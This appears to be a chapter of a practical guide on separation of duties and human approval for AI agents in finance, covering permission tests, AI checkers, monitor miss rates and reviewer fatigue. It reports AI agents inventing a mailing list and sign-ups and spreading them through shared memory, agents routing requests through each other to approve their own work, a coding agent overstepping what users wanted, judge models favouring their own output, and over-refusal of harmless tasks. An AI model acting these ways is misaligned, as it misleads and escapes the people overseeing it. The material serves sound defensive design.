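An agent with narrow permissions can still cause trouble if the same person configures it and reviews its work. COSO therefore tells firms to separate the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its output.

In COSO's example, an agent posts reconciliations automatically when its confidence is high enough. Suppose it handles 1,000 matches a day, and a 95% threshold sends 60 of them to a reviewer, who needs five minutes for each, or five hours in total. If the reviewer can lower the threshold to 85%, perhaps only 15 matches will need review, which will take 75 minutes. Even an honest reviewer who is tired has a good reason to make the change, but nobody will then check the other 45 matches, which the agent was less sure of than those it already posted automatically.

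COSO calls this kind of drift "threshold creep" and also warns of fraud through malicious changes to the settings. It recommends locking the settings, requiring several parties to approve any change, and having people repeat some reconciliations by hand, which matters because the manual work doesn't depend on the threshold.

The same risk applies to an agent that decides who reviews what. COSO describes one that sent audit work to a junior employee because somebody had mislabeled the employee's expertise. A similar mistake could send a payment for approval to the person who ordered the goods. COSO recommends simulating changes to these routing rules before using them.

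Leeson had a comparable advantage over his colleagues. Shale reports in *Euromoney* that Leeson had developed and installed the Singapore subsidiary's back-office system himself.

### Who owns it

Ownership is easier to overlook because an owner may have no password to the agent. But if one person owns both the agent that pays suppliers and the agent that reconciles the payments, that person decides what counts as an error in both. An engineer who receives two reasonable-looking requests from the same owner may carry out both without noticing that together they hide a problem.

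Even when two agents have separate owners, those owners eventually report to the same person. If the finance director can order both owners to make changes and neither owner can appeal to the risk committee, the finance director effectively controls both agents.

### Testing who can reach what

Saltzer and Schroeder described an early version of the problem by asking, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara can open the file, and also whether O'Hara can change the list of people who can open it, change who controls that list, and so on.

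A firm can ask the same question about duties:

1. List the duties in the process and the pairs that no one party should hold.
2. For each person and agent, list the duties they can carry out directly.
3. Add any duty that an agent will carry out at their request.
4. Add the duties of every agent whose instructions, thresholds or permissions they can change alone, or whose engineer must do as they ask.
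5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each agent added, until nothing new appears.

Separation of duties fails if any one person or agent can perform both duties in a pair, directly or through an agent. Whether this is possible has to be judged by what the surrounding systems allow an agent to do, because whoever controls the agent's instructions can rewrite them.

Step 3 is necessary because agents can ask each other for things. According to an industry analysis Jing cites, people can't approve their own requests, but agents can by routing them through each other. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' permissions, notes that a single action may have effects across tools, other agents and outside services. A list of direct permissions would miss these effects.

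### Purchasing and payment at a wholesaler

Suppose three people and four agents handle purchasing at a small wholesaler. In the purchasing system, a supplier agent maintains suppliers' names and bank details, and an ordering agent places orders. In the accounting system, a payment agent pays an invoice if it matches an order and a delivery record, and a reconciliation agent compares the ledger with the bank statement. The buyer can also place orders, the warehouse manager confirms deliveries, and the accountant investigates any differences the reconciliation agent finds.

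The wholesaler lists five incompatible pairs.

| Pair of duties | What one party could do with both |
|---|---|
| Suppliers and payments | Invent a supplier and pay it |
| Orders and payments | Order from a friend's company and pay before anything arrives |
| Deliveries and payments | Confirm a false delivery and pay for it |
| Payments and reconciliation | Pay the wrong account and report that the books agree |
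| Orders and deliveries | Order goods, confirm a false delivery and let the payment agent pay |

Maintaining suppliers and placing orders are not on the list, because someone else still has to confirm the delivery before the wholesaler pays.

The buyer led the project to introduce the agents and can still configure the supplier, ordering and payment agents. The accountant configures the reconciliation agent. It takes two of the three people to give anyone new access to either system, so nobody can take on another duty alone.

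| Party | Suppliers | Orders | Deliveries | Payments | Reconciliation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier agent | Directly | – | – | – | – | Passes |
| Ordering agent | By asking the supplier agent | Directly | – | – | – | Passes |
| Payment agent | – | – | – | Directly | – | Passes |
| Reconciliation agent | – | – | – | – | Directly | Passes |
| Buyer | By reconfiguring | Directly | – | By reconfiguring | – | **Fails** |
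| Warehouse manager | – | – | Directly | – | – | Passes |
| Accountant | – | – | – | – | Directly | Passes |

The buyer has two conflicts, because a person who controls payments should not also control suppliers or orders. In the purchasing system, the buyer controls suppliers and orders, a combination the wholesaler allows. In the accounting system, the buyer controls only payments. A check within each system would therefore miss both conflicts, and someone has to compare the two systems' lists to find them.

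Even an honest buyer could make fraud possible. To save time, the buyer might tell the supplier agent to accept small suppliers without a check and the payment agent to pay invoices under £500 without an order or a delivery record. A fraudster who registered as a small supplier and sent a £450 invoice every week would collect £22,500 in 50 weeks. The reconciliation agent would find nothing wrong, because the ledger and the bank statement would show the same payments.

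Acciarri and Sullivan describe the same blind spot at the technology company that paid more in commission than it earned on some sales. The company passed every access review because no agent had conflicting permissions within its own system. They advise firms to test separation of duties across the whole transaction.

### Repairing the design

Having the accountant rather than the buyer configure the payment agent wouldn't solve the problem, because the accountant would then have access to both payments and reconciliation, which is also a forbidden pair. The warehouse manager can't take over the payment agent either, because deliveries conflict with payments.

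The wholesaler therefore has to move reconciliation as well. The warehouse manager takes over investigating differences, and the buyer configures the agent that finds them.

| Person | Original design | After moving only payments | After moving reconciliation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Suppliers, orders, payments: **fails** | Suppliers, orders: passes | Suppliers, orders, reconciliation: passes |
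| Warehouse manager | Deliveries: passes | Deliveries: passes | Deliveries, reconciliation: passes |
| Accountant | Reconciliation: passes | Payments, reconciliation: **fails** | Payments: passes |

The four agents' own rows don't change, so the whole design now passes. The new arrangement also satisfies COSO's rule for the reconciliation agent, which the accountant previously both configured and reviewed. The warehouse manager will need some training, but comparing a list of differences with invoices is not difficult.

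Under COSO's rule, the accountant also shouldn't decide on the invoices that the payment agent escalates. Giving that decision to the buyer or the warehouse manager alone would combine another forbidden pair of duties, so both have to sign. Having two people sign a few difficult invoices costs less than hiring a fourth person.

The wholesaler has to repeat the test whenever somebody gains access, an agent gains a tool or a colleague goes on holiday. If the warehouse manager is away for a week, neither the buyer, who controls orders, nor the accountant, who controls payments, can safely confirm deliveries. A warehouse assistant could confirm them, or the wholesaler could delay paying the supplier until the manager returns. Giving the accountant the manager's password would be easier, but it would undo the separation by letting one person both confirm deliveries and control payments.

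A pass is only as reliable as the list of pairs being checked. It also doesn't rule out collusion. The warehouse manager and a dishonest supplier could still get a false delivery past the payment agent, so the wholesaler needs to count its stock. The test works best where one organization governs every agent, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance. The wholesaler can't list what a supplier's agent can reach, so it should treat anything that agent sends as a claim to check.

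### When there are too few people

Many firms have fewer than three people to divide the work among. Suppose a shop has an owner, a bookkeeper and one agent that handles its invoices. The bookkeeper configures the agent, checks its work and reconciles the accounts, so the duties are not separated. Adding a second agent to do the reconciliation would not help if the bookkeeper configured that one too.

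The shop can reduce the risk from duties it cannot separate by using other checks, called compensating controls. Its bank may already offer one. RBS's *Post 27th August 2026 roles in Bankline*, a guide to the bank's online service for businesses, lists separate roles for raising payments, approving payments, and administration. The bookkeeper could raise the payments that the agent prepares, and the owner could approve them. The owner should also keep the administrator role, or at least find out whether administrators can grant themselves other roles.

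An outside accountant could reconcile the accounts each month using a view-only role. But the shop should read the role's full description first, because an RBS "account viewer" can also stop cheques and order cheque books.

Another option is to give the agent less to do. Koch and Wellbrock, writing for small and medium-sized companies, distinguish three kinds of agents, which only read and draft, prepare actions for a person to confirm, or handle standard cases alone. They consider high-value payments without human approval unsuitable as a starting point. If the agent prepares payments and the owner releases them, those two duties are already separate.

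If the shop can't prevent a bad payment, it can try to find it quickly. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this approach to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in easily, but only by damaging the cabinet, so the break-in will be noticed. They warned that the approach works less well on computers, where a clever intruder can erase the signs of a break-in. The shop's owner should therefore get the statement directly from the bank, since neither the bookkeeper nor the agent can edit the bank's copy.

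How often the owner should check depends on how much the agent can spend. If the limit is £2,000 a day, a weekly check caps the loss at about £10,000 and a monthly check at about £42,000, assuming 21 working days a month. Without a limit, even frequent checks may come too late. At Barings, a quarter of the eventual gross losses occurred on a single day.

A sole owner can worry less about their own row in the test, because they would mostly be stealing from themselves. If the shop has other investors or a bank loan, those investors or the bank also have reason to care about that row.

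### The cost in speed

Firms buy agents largely for their speed, and separating duties adds steps. If every payment had to pass through three people, the wholesaler might gain little over paying its invoices by hand.

But most of the separation in the wholesaler's design adds very little delay. The ordering agent and the payment agent can exchange records in seconds, no matter who configures them. People have extra work mostly when someone changes an agent or when the agents can't settle an invoice. If the wholesaler changes an agent's settings four times a month and each change waits a day for a colleague's approval, ordinary invoices still go through without waiting. The section on what people must approve covers cases where a person has to check individual actions.

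Strict rules stop some legitimate work. Jing's full system refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. At that rate, a company with 80 legitimate invoices a day would have about nine wrongly refused. If a clerk takes six minutes per invoice, those nine would take nearly an hour, compared with eight hours to process all 80 by hand. The real rate for invoices could be much higher or lower, so a firm should measure it during a trial. The objection to strict rules holds if staff spend more time on refusals than the agent saves.

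A firm can also save time by letting one person lower a payment limit and requiring a second person's approval only to raise it. Similarly, stopping an agent should be easier than restarting it. If the wholesaler expects a rush before a holiday, two people can approve in advance a higher limit that expires afterwards.

The number of people involved should also depend on who uses the agent. *Access Control and Segregation of Duties*, an unofficial guide for US financial firms that build agents with Microsoft's tools, requires no separation for an agent that one person uses privately. Someone other than the creator must approve an agent that a team shares, and four different people must create, review, approve and deploy a customer-facing agent. The guide also warns that checks based on employees' security groups may miss the identities that automated programs use, so a firm could follow all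 these rules for its staff and still overlook what its agents can do.

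## Using one AI agent to check another

Access rules can stop a payment agent from altering the work of the agent that checks it, but both agents could still misread the same invoice. A second agent is therefore only a partial substitute for the separate checker called for in the previous section.

Suppose the retailer adds an agent that reviews every payment its accounts-payable agent prepares. The new agent has its own credentials, can hold a payment but not change it, and takes instructions from a different member of staff. Its permissions are therefore independent of the first agent's, which an auditor can confirm from the access lists. Its judgement would also be independent if it were no more likely to make a mistake on the invoices the first agent gets wrong than on any others. The retailer has to measure this because it can't be determined from access lists.

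### How many errors get through

The calculation is short. The maker here is the agent that prepares the payments.

surviving errors = invoices × maker's error rate × chance that the checker misses an error

The retailer receives 10,000 invoices in about 125 working days. If the maker gets 4% of them wrong, it makes 400 errors. The miss rates below are illustrative, and the table assumes that the checker never holds up a correct invoice.

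| Checker's miss rate | Errors caught | Errors that survive | Share of approved invoices that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0 | 400 | 4.0% |
| 60% | 160 | 240 | 2.4% |
| 10% | 360 | 40 | 0.4% |

A checker's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how many errors it misses. A checker that missed half of the 400 errors but made no other mistakes would still judge about 98% of the invoices correctly, and one that approved every invoice would judge about 96% correctly.

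Adding a second checker may also help less than the retailer expects. Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, the second checker reduces the 40 errors the first one missed to 4. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 20 remain.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 language models, mostly through two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different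 companies.

The 60% is not the rate at which a checker misses errors, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose the checker works out for itself which order an invoice belongs to, and approves the payment if its answer matches the maker's. It misses an error only if it is also wrong, and wrong in the same way:

miss rate = chance that the checker is also wrong × chance that the two wrong answers match

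If the checker is also wrong on 30% of the maker's errors and the wrong answers match 60% of the time, it misses 18% of errors, or 72 of the 400. The 30% is invented, and the retailer would have to find its own figure. Wrong answers always match on a yes-or-no question such as "Should we pay this?", because only one answer can be wrong. Asking the checker for the order number, the amount and the delivery date gives wrong answers more chances to differ.

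The models in that study are now old, but newer results look similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on what such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes would carry the same information:

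effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 effective votes. All nine agreed on 319 sentence pairs, and they were wrong on 29 of them. The panel did no better than its best member. People often disagree about such sentences, so a panel might do better on invoices. However, Kohli again found about two effective votes when the models had to choose the better of two answers.

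*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that the correlation between pairs of models doesn't show how often a whole group fails together. In its tests, all the models failed on the same 5.2% of one set of maths problems, but each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one model. A firm therefore needs to count joint failures on its own work, since a figure from another task could be far too high or too low.

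### Judges that favour familiar work

An AI judge, a language model that grades other models' output, can be lenient towards work like its own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges on requirements that a program could verify, such as an answer containing no commas. When an answer failed a requirement, a judge could be over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the judge's own model had written it. In coding tests, GPT-5 judged 97% of requirements correctly, more than any other judge, but it was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. A majority vote among five judges reduced the bias without removing it.

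Switching to another company's model may not be enough, because models also share a preference for machine-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by the same five models. The models showed no detectable extra preference for their own writing, but each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. A fraudster who has a language model write the invoice and covering email might benefit from the same preference, although choosing a product description is different from approving a payment.

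Evidence is mixed on an obvious precaution, blind review, in which the checker doesn't know who did the work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges gave biased verdicts when work was labeled as their own or another's. Without labels, judges showed no significant preference for their own work once the results were adjusted for quality and for how strict each judge was. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), by contrast, hiding which model had written a medical answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

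Style probably explains the difference. Judges in the labelling experiment assessed selections, which carry few traces of how a model writes, while the medical answers were ordinary prose. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also identifies text style as a factor, and Żatuchin reports that rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half. The retailer can go further by giving the checker only the original invoice and the fields to verify, with none of the maker's prose.

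### Following the other agent

A checker that sees the maker's answer may simply adopt it. Researchers call this conformity, after experiments in which people gave up correct answers because everyone else in the room disagreed.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, had 23 models answer questions alone and then again after seeing other models' supposed answers. One wrong peer, the condition closest to a maker and a checker, overturned 11.2% of correct answers on general knowledge, 36.5% on hard science questions and 42.5% on factual recall. Four peers giving the same wrong answer overturned 22.8%, 54.8% and 71.0%.

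A model told to resist its peers also resists them when they are correct. With the strongest published method that Hussain and Nielbo tested, models kept 7.9 points more of their correct general-knowledge answers but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. Asking the models to reason step by step improved both figures, but only on subjects where they could reliably work out the answer themselves.

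Discussion between agents also seems to spread errors more easily than it corrects them. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), four small models saw the answers of six simulated peers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were split and 62.9% when all six were wrong. When all six were correct, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose only from 32.7% to 51.5%. Part of the gap between these two effects may arise because the questions a model gets wrong are harder.

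Whether a model adopts its peers' wrong answer depends partly on how the prompt describes them. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models a unanimous wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the prompt didn't identify the peers, and 17.4% when it described them as fellow AI assistants. Adding a correct dissenter from the same group made no real difference, although Hussain and Nielbo found that a dissenter did help. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the rate for unidentified peers from 13.3% to 6.7%.

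These experiments used open-weight models, many of them small, so the models in commercial agents may conform less. The checker should still record its own answer before it receives the maker's, and an ordinary program should compare the two, because this precaution takes little effort. If the answers differ, the program should hold the payment for a person to review, without giving either agent a chance to persuade the other.

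### The mailing list that never existed

AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents pursue long projects. Each agent has its own computer and writes its own memory, and they all share a group chat. In 2025, agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set out to hold an event for 100 people in San Francisco. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told the agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. The second agent instead created an empty file with the list's name.

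All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several people repeatedly told them the list had never existed. One agent tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the project's helpdesk.

Using models from three companies didn't help, because the agents relied on each other's messages and notes. They also came to believe that some real event sign-ups had been lost. In a message reproduced in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, the operator explained that one agent had probably made these up "and then you all recorded it to your memory". Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that this happens when agents repeatedly summarize their notes until only the conclusion remains, and the next agent receives it without the evidence.

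Newer models may invent less, but agents would still spread whatever they did invent through a shared memory. If the retailer's payment agent writes "delivery confirmed" in a file that the checker also reads, the checker will find support for the payment there even if nothing arrived. The checker should look at the warehouse's own record instead. One agent in AI Village eventually made this kind of check when it opened the actual sign-up form and found eight genuine replies, according to AI Digest's timeline, which a language model summarized.

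### The case for several models, and the alternatives

COSO is more favourable towards AI checkers. It argues that firms can use generative AI to cross-check outputs across independent models and so detect inconsistency, bias or drift on a scale that would otherwise be impractical. The point about scale is fair, since checking 10,000 invoices by hand at six minutes each would take 1,000 hours. But models from different companies can share many errors, so they may not be independent.

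There is good evidence that a different model is at least a better checker than the same one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models as both solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. Checking worked best across model families and worst when a model checked itself. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Better problem-solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

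Lu and colleagues measure a checker's usefulness by its "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share the maker gets right unaided. In the retailer's example, the maker is right 96% of the time. With the checker that misses 10% of errors, 99.6% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 3.6 points. With the one that misses 60%, 97.6% are correct, a gain of 1.6 points.

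The gains were largest for mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. They were smaller for factual questions, which take the same knowledge to check as to answer. An AI checker should therefore be more useful for checking an invoice's arithmetic than for deciding whether "site services, phase 2" describes work the retailer ordered. But an ordinary program can check that arithmetic more reliably than either agent.

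Besides multi-model validation, COSO lists human review, tests on known cases, monitoring for anomalies and outside certification. Its version of multi-model validation includes comparing an AI's output with a fixed algorithm. The main remedies for shared errors compare as follows.

| Remedy | What it catches best | What it leaves | Use in accounts payable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Quirks of one model or family | Mistakes that most models make | Reading unusual invoices |
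| Fixed rules | Duplicates, wrong totals, broken limits | Anything nobody wrote a rule for | Every invoice, before the AI checker sees it |
| Outside data | Facts the maker invented or misread | Errors in the outside record | Warehouse records and suppliers' statements |
| Blind review | Errors the checker would have copied | Errors it makes unaided | Hiding the maker's answer and explanation |
| Human sampling | Errors that all the models share | Errors outside the sample | Rechecking random approved invoices |

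Checks that use fixed rules and outside data should come first because they don't depend on a language model's judgement. A second model is most useful for the errors those checks miss. Suppose the agent being checked makes 400 errors, and half of them break a rule that a program can test. An AI checker that misses 60% of the errors it reviews would leave 240 if it worked alone, but 120 if the program caught those 200 first.

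### What to measure first

Before counting an AI checker as a control, the retailer needs to know how often it misses the kinds of error the maker makes. At a 4% error rate, 300 real errors would take about 94 working days to accumulate, so the retailer will probably have to plant some test errors. It should model them on real mistakes, since catching an obviously absurd invoice shows very little about the checker. If the checker misses 30 of 300, its miss rate is about 10%, give or take three or four points. The retailer should also add up the value of the errors missed, because one missed invoice for £1,900 costs more than fifty for £10.

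Planted errors can't reveal mistakes that nobody thought of. To find those, a person has to recheck a random sample of invoices that both agents approved, without seeing either agent's reasoning. In a sample of 300, the retailer should expect to find about one error if the checker misses 10% of errors and about seven if it misses 60%, so a sample that size is usually enough to distinguish a good checker from a poor one.

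False alarms also matter because staff who find that most alerts are false may stop reading them carefully. A checker that catches 360 of 400 errors but also holds 5% of the 9,600 correct invoices sends staff 840 invoices, 480 of which are correct. COSO suggests tracking recall, the share of errors that a monitoring system catches, and precision, the share of its alerts that are justified. In this example, recall is 90% and precision is 43%.

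To measure conformity, the retailer can run the same faulty invoices through the checker with and without the maker's answer visible. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 25% when the answer is visible, the checker is copying the maker, and the retailer should hide the answer.

All of these results are no longer valid once either agent changes. A supplier could even move both agents to the same model in one update, which would leave their permissions unchanged but make them much less independent of each other. COSO warns that "monitoring systems themselves need monitoring". In its example, a system that monitors expenses is retrained if its precision or recall falls below a set level, and people must compare the new version with the old one before it goes live.

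The retailer should decide what result it needs before it runs the tests. If it can tolerate 50 wrong payments in 10,000, the checker may miss at most 12.5% of the maker's 400 errors. A checker that misses 18% would let 72 wrong payments through. The retailer could still use it to find mistakes, but shouldn't raise a payment limit or drop another check because of it.

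## Deciding what people must approve

If the retailer's AI checker misses 18% of wrong payments, someone has to decide which payments a person should review before they go out. People who approve hundreds of requests a day tend to stop reading them, so having a person review every payment may not be the safest choice.

### Which actions to reserve

IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and letting users add their own limits. A firm can turn that advice into five tests.

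| Test | Question | Example for a person to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | If this is wrong, can the retailer undo the consequences? | Deleting a supplier's payment history |
| Amount | What would the mistake cost, once or repeated all day? | An invoice above £2,000 |
| Outside effect | Will a customer or supplier act on it? | An email that departs from the standard wording |
| Novelty | Has the agent done this before, for this supplier? | A first payment, or an invoice for twice the supplier's usual amount |
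| Low confidence | Do the records disagree, or is the agent unsure? | A delivery note with an unreadable quantity |

The retailer has to combine these tests. Every payment is hard to reverse once the bank has sent it, so testing only for irreversibility would send all 80 daily invoices to a person. The combined tests distinguish a £15 payment to a regular supplier, where a mistake would lose little money, from a first payment of £6,000 to a new supplier, which is large and novel as well as irreversible.

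*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a practical order for applying the rules. The software first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on a low-risk list, and sends whatever remains to a person. This covers much of the novelty test, because an action nobody anticipated matches neither list and so goes to a person.

Low confidence is the least reliable test if it depends on the model's own estimate. In one part of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of AI question answering, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, and 17.1% of them were wrong. A rule that sent answers below 90 to a person would have sent none of them, including the about 21 that were wrong. A low score is still a good reason to involve a person, but the other four tests should apply even when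 the score is high. Disagreement between the invoice and the warehouse's record is a better warning, because a program can detect it without asking the model how sure it is.

### How many reviewers it takes

The cost of approval is easy to calculate:

reviewer-hours = actions × share sent to people × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose the retailer's agents take 2,000 actions a day and a proper review takes three minutes. Reviewing every action would take 100 hours a day, which would require 20 people if each can review for five hours. If people reviewed only the riskiest 5%, one person could do the 100 reviews in five hours.

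This saving depends on the software that picks the 5%. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 actions are dangerous. Some never reach a person because the sorting misses them, and the reviewer approves some of the others by mistake:

dangerous actions carried out = dangerous actions × (sorting miss rate + sorting catch rate × reviewer's miss rate)

| Sorting misses | Reviewer misses | Never reach a person | Approved by mistake | Carried out |
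|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 17% | 10% | 3.4 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 10% | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 17% | 50% | 3.4 | 8.3 | 11.7 |

The 17% figure comes from a real test, though in programming. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a second AI model judges a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. Anthropic tested the system on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the second model let 17% through. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

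In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The retailer would have the same problem if a buyer told an agent to "sort out the furniture supplier" and it cancelled an order. The software should accept an approval only if it names the action, the target and the amount.

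The reviewer can't find the 3.4 dangerous actions that the sorting misses each day, because they never enter the queue. The retailer can look for them by having someone check 40 of the other 1,900 actions at random, which takes two more hours a day. Over 20 working days, the sample would include about 1.4 of the missed actions on average, with a roughly 75% chance of finding at least one. These checks are too slow to stop any particular action, but they would probably show within a month or two that the rules miss some dangerous actions.

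### Four forms of approval

The retailer also has to decide when the person gets involved.

| Form | What it can prevent | Main weakness | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Any bad action that the reviewer recognizes | Reviewers get tired and approve out of habit | An agent's trial period |
| Approval of a plan | A bad approach, before any harm occurs | The agent may depart from the plan | Clearing a backlog of old invoices |
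| Approval of exceptions | Bad actions that the rules pick out | Anything the rules miss | Daily invoices |
| Later sampling | Repetition of a fault | The sampled actions have already happened | Small refunds |

Reviewing exceptions works well alongside sampling, because sampling covers the actions that nobody reviewed beforehand. Approving each action takes the most effort, but some evidence suggests that it protects better than rules people write for themselves.

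*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task, such as reading the user's private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. For another group, an AI model had already sorted the actions, and participants saw only the doubtful ones. The last group wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action.

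People who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the seven out-of-scope actions, compared with 53.9% for those with AI sorting and about 40% for those who wrote rules. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions the software asked them about.

The result for the AI sorting group is more worrying for a firm. The model sent all seven out-of-scope actions to every participant, and people still approved 46% of them.

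Yan assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group, so the comparison isn't fully random. Some participants may also have been happy to buy travel insurance they hadn't asked for, whereas a company's reviewer should not be happy to approve unrequested purchases. But an "ask" rule clearly postpones a decision. If the head of accounts payable already knows that the agent should never pay a supplier before delivery, the rule for those payments should be "never".

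### How often people say yes

Anthropic earlier reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. People seem to think harder about one plan than about the fiftieth command, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

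Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined about AI agents and users' files. The user had let the agent act without asking in 80 of these, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files.

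*Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, cautions against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because people may approve out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. An unbroken record of approvals may therefore be a poor reason for a firm to give an agent more authority.

### Experiments on fatigue

The largest experiment also comes from Anthropic, which paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew the company was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

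Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

A human reviewer who sees only the commands that an automated check has passed may add very little. The check let 116 of the commands through, and the human testers refused only six of those. At their usual rate they would have refused about 16, so they did even worse on the cases where the retailer would most need them.

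Anthropic sells the product that did better. The testers also worked on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than an accountant approving a real payment. The drop over time may overstate the effect of fatigue if testers who clicked quickly saw more requests. Even so, a 13.6% catch rate is so low that a firm should test its own reviewers before relying on them.

### Experiments on automation bias

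People get tired when they receive too many requests, but they can also trust a machine too much on a single case. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from about 82% to 46%.

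Experience helped, but the experts still got more than half of those scans wrong, even though they could have reached the right answer by reading the scan and ignoring the suggestion. The retailer should therefore let reviewers of difficult cases look at the documents before they see the agent's recommendation.

In their "AI employee" experiment, Wiles and colleagues also measured how readily managers ask for another review. In the comparison group, 98% asked for one when it was free, and 45% did when an unnecessary request reduced their payment. A "send to someone else" button with no penalty for unnecessary requests could therefore fill a senior reviewer's queue with documents that nobody has read properly.

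### What accountants do

To study accountants using generative AI in their normal work, Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed records from 79 small and medium-sized firms that used AI accounting software. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when it was flagged as uncertain.

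According to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), which quotes the paper, more experienced accountants used the software slightly more for categorizing transactions and slightly less for accruals, which require estimating costs the firm has not yet been billed for.

Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, and their firms kept more detailed ledgers. Better-run firms may have adopted AI first, so the software may not have caused these differences. But a pilot experiment that randomly assigned AI help found that it made people faster and more accurate at categorizing accounts.

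These accountants used software that mostly suggested categories, which is easier to supervise than an agent that pays people. The difference between senior and junior staff should still worry the retailer. Approving an agent's exceptions looks like routine work, so a manager will be tempted to give it to the newest clerk, who is probably the least likely to question the agent.

### Approving an output is different from checking it

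COSO distinguishes relying on an AI system from checking its work independently. A firm relies on the system when managers use its output as part of their evidence that a control over financial reporting works, for example, when a manager approves journal entries after seeing only the AI's matches. The firm does not rely on the AI in this sense if a control owner repeats the matching and documents the review.

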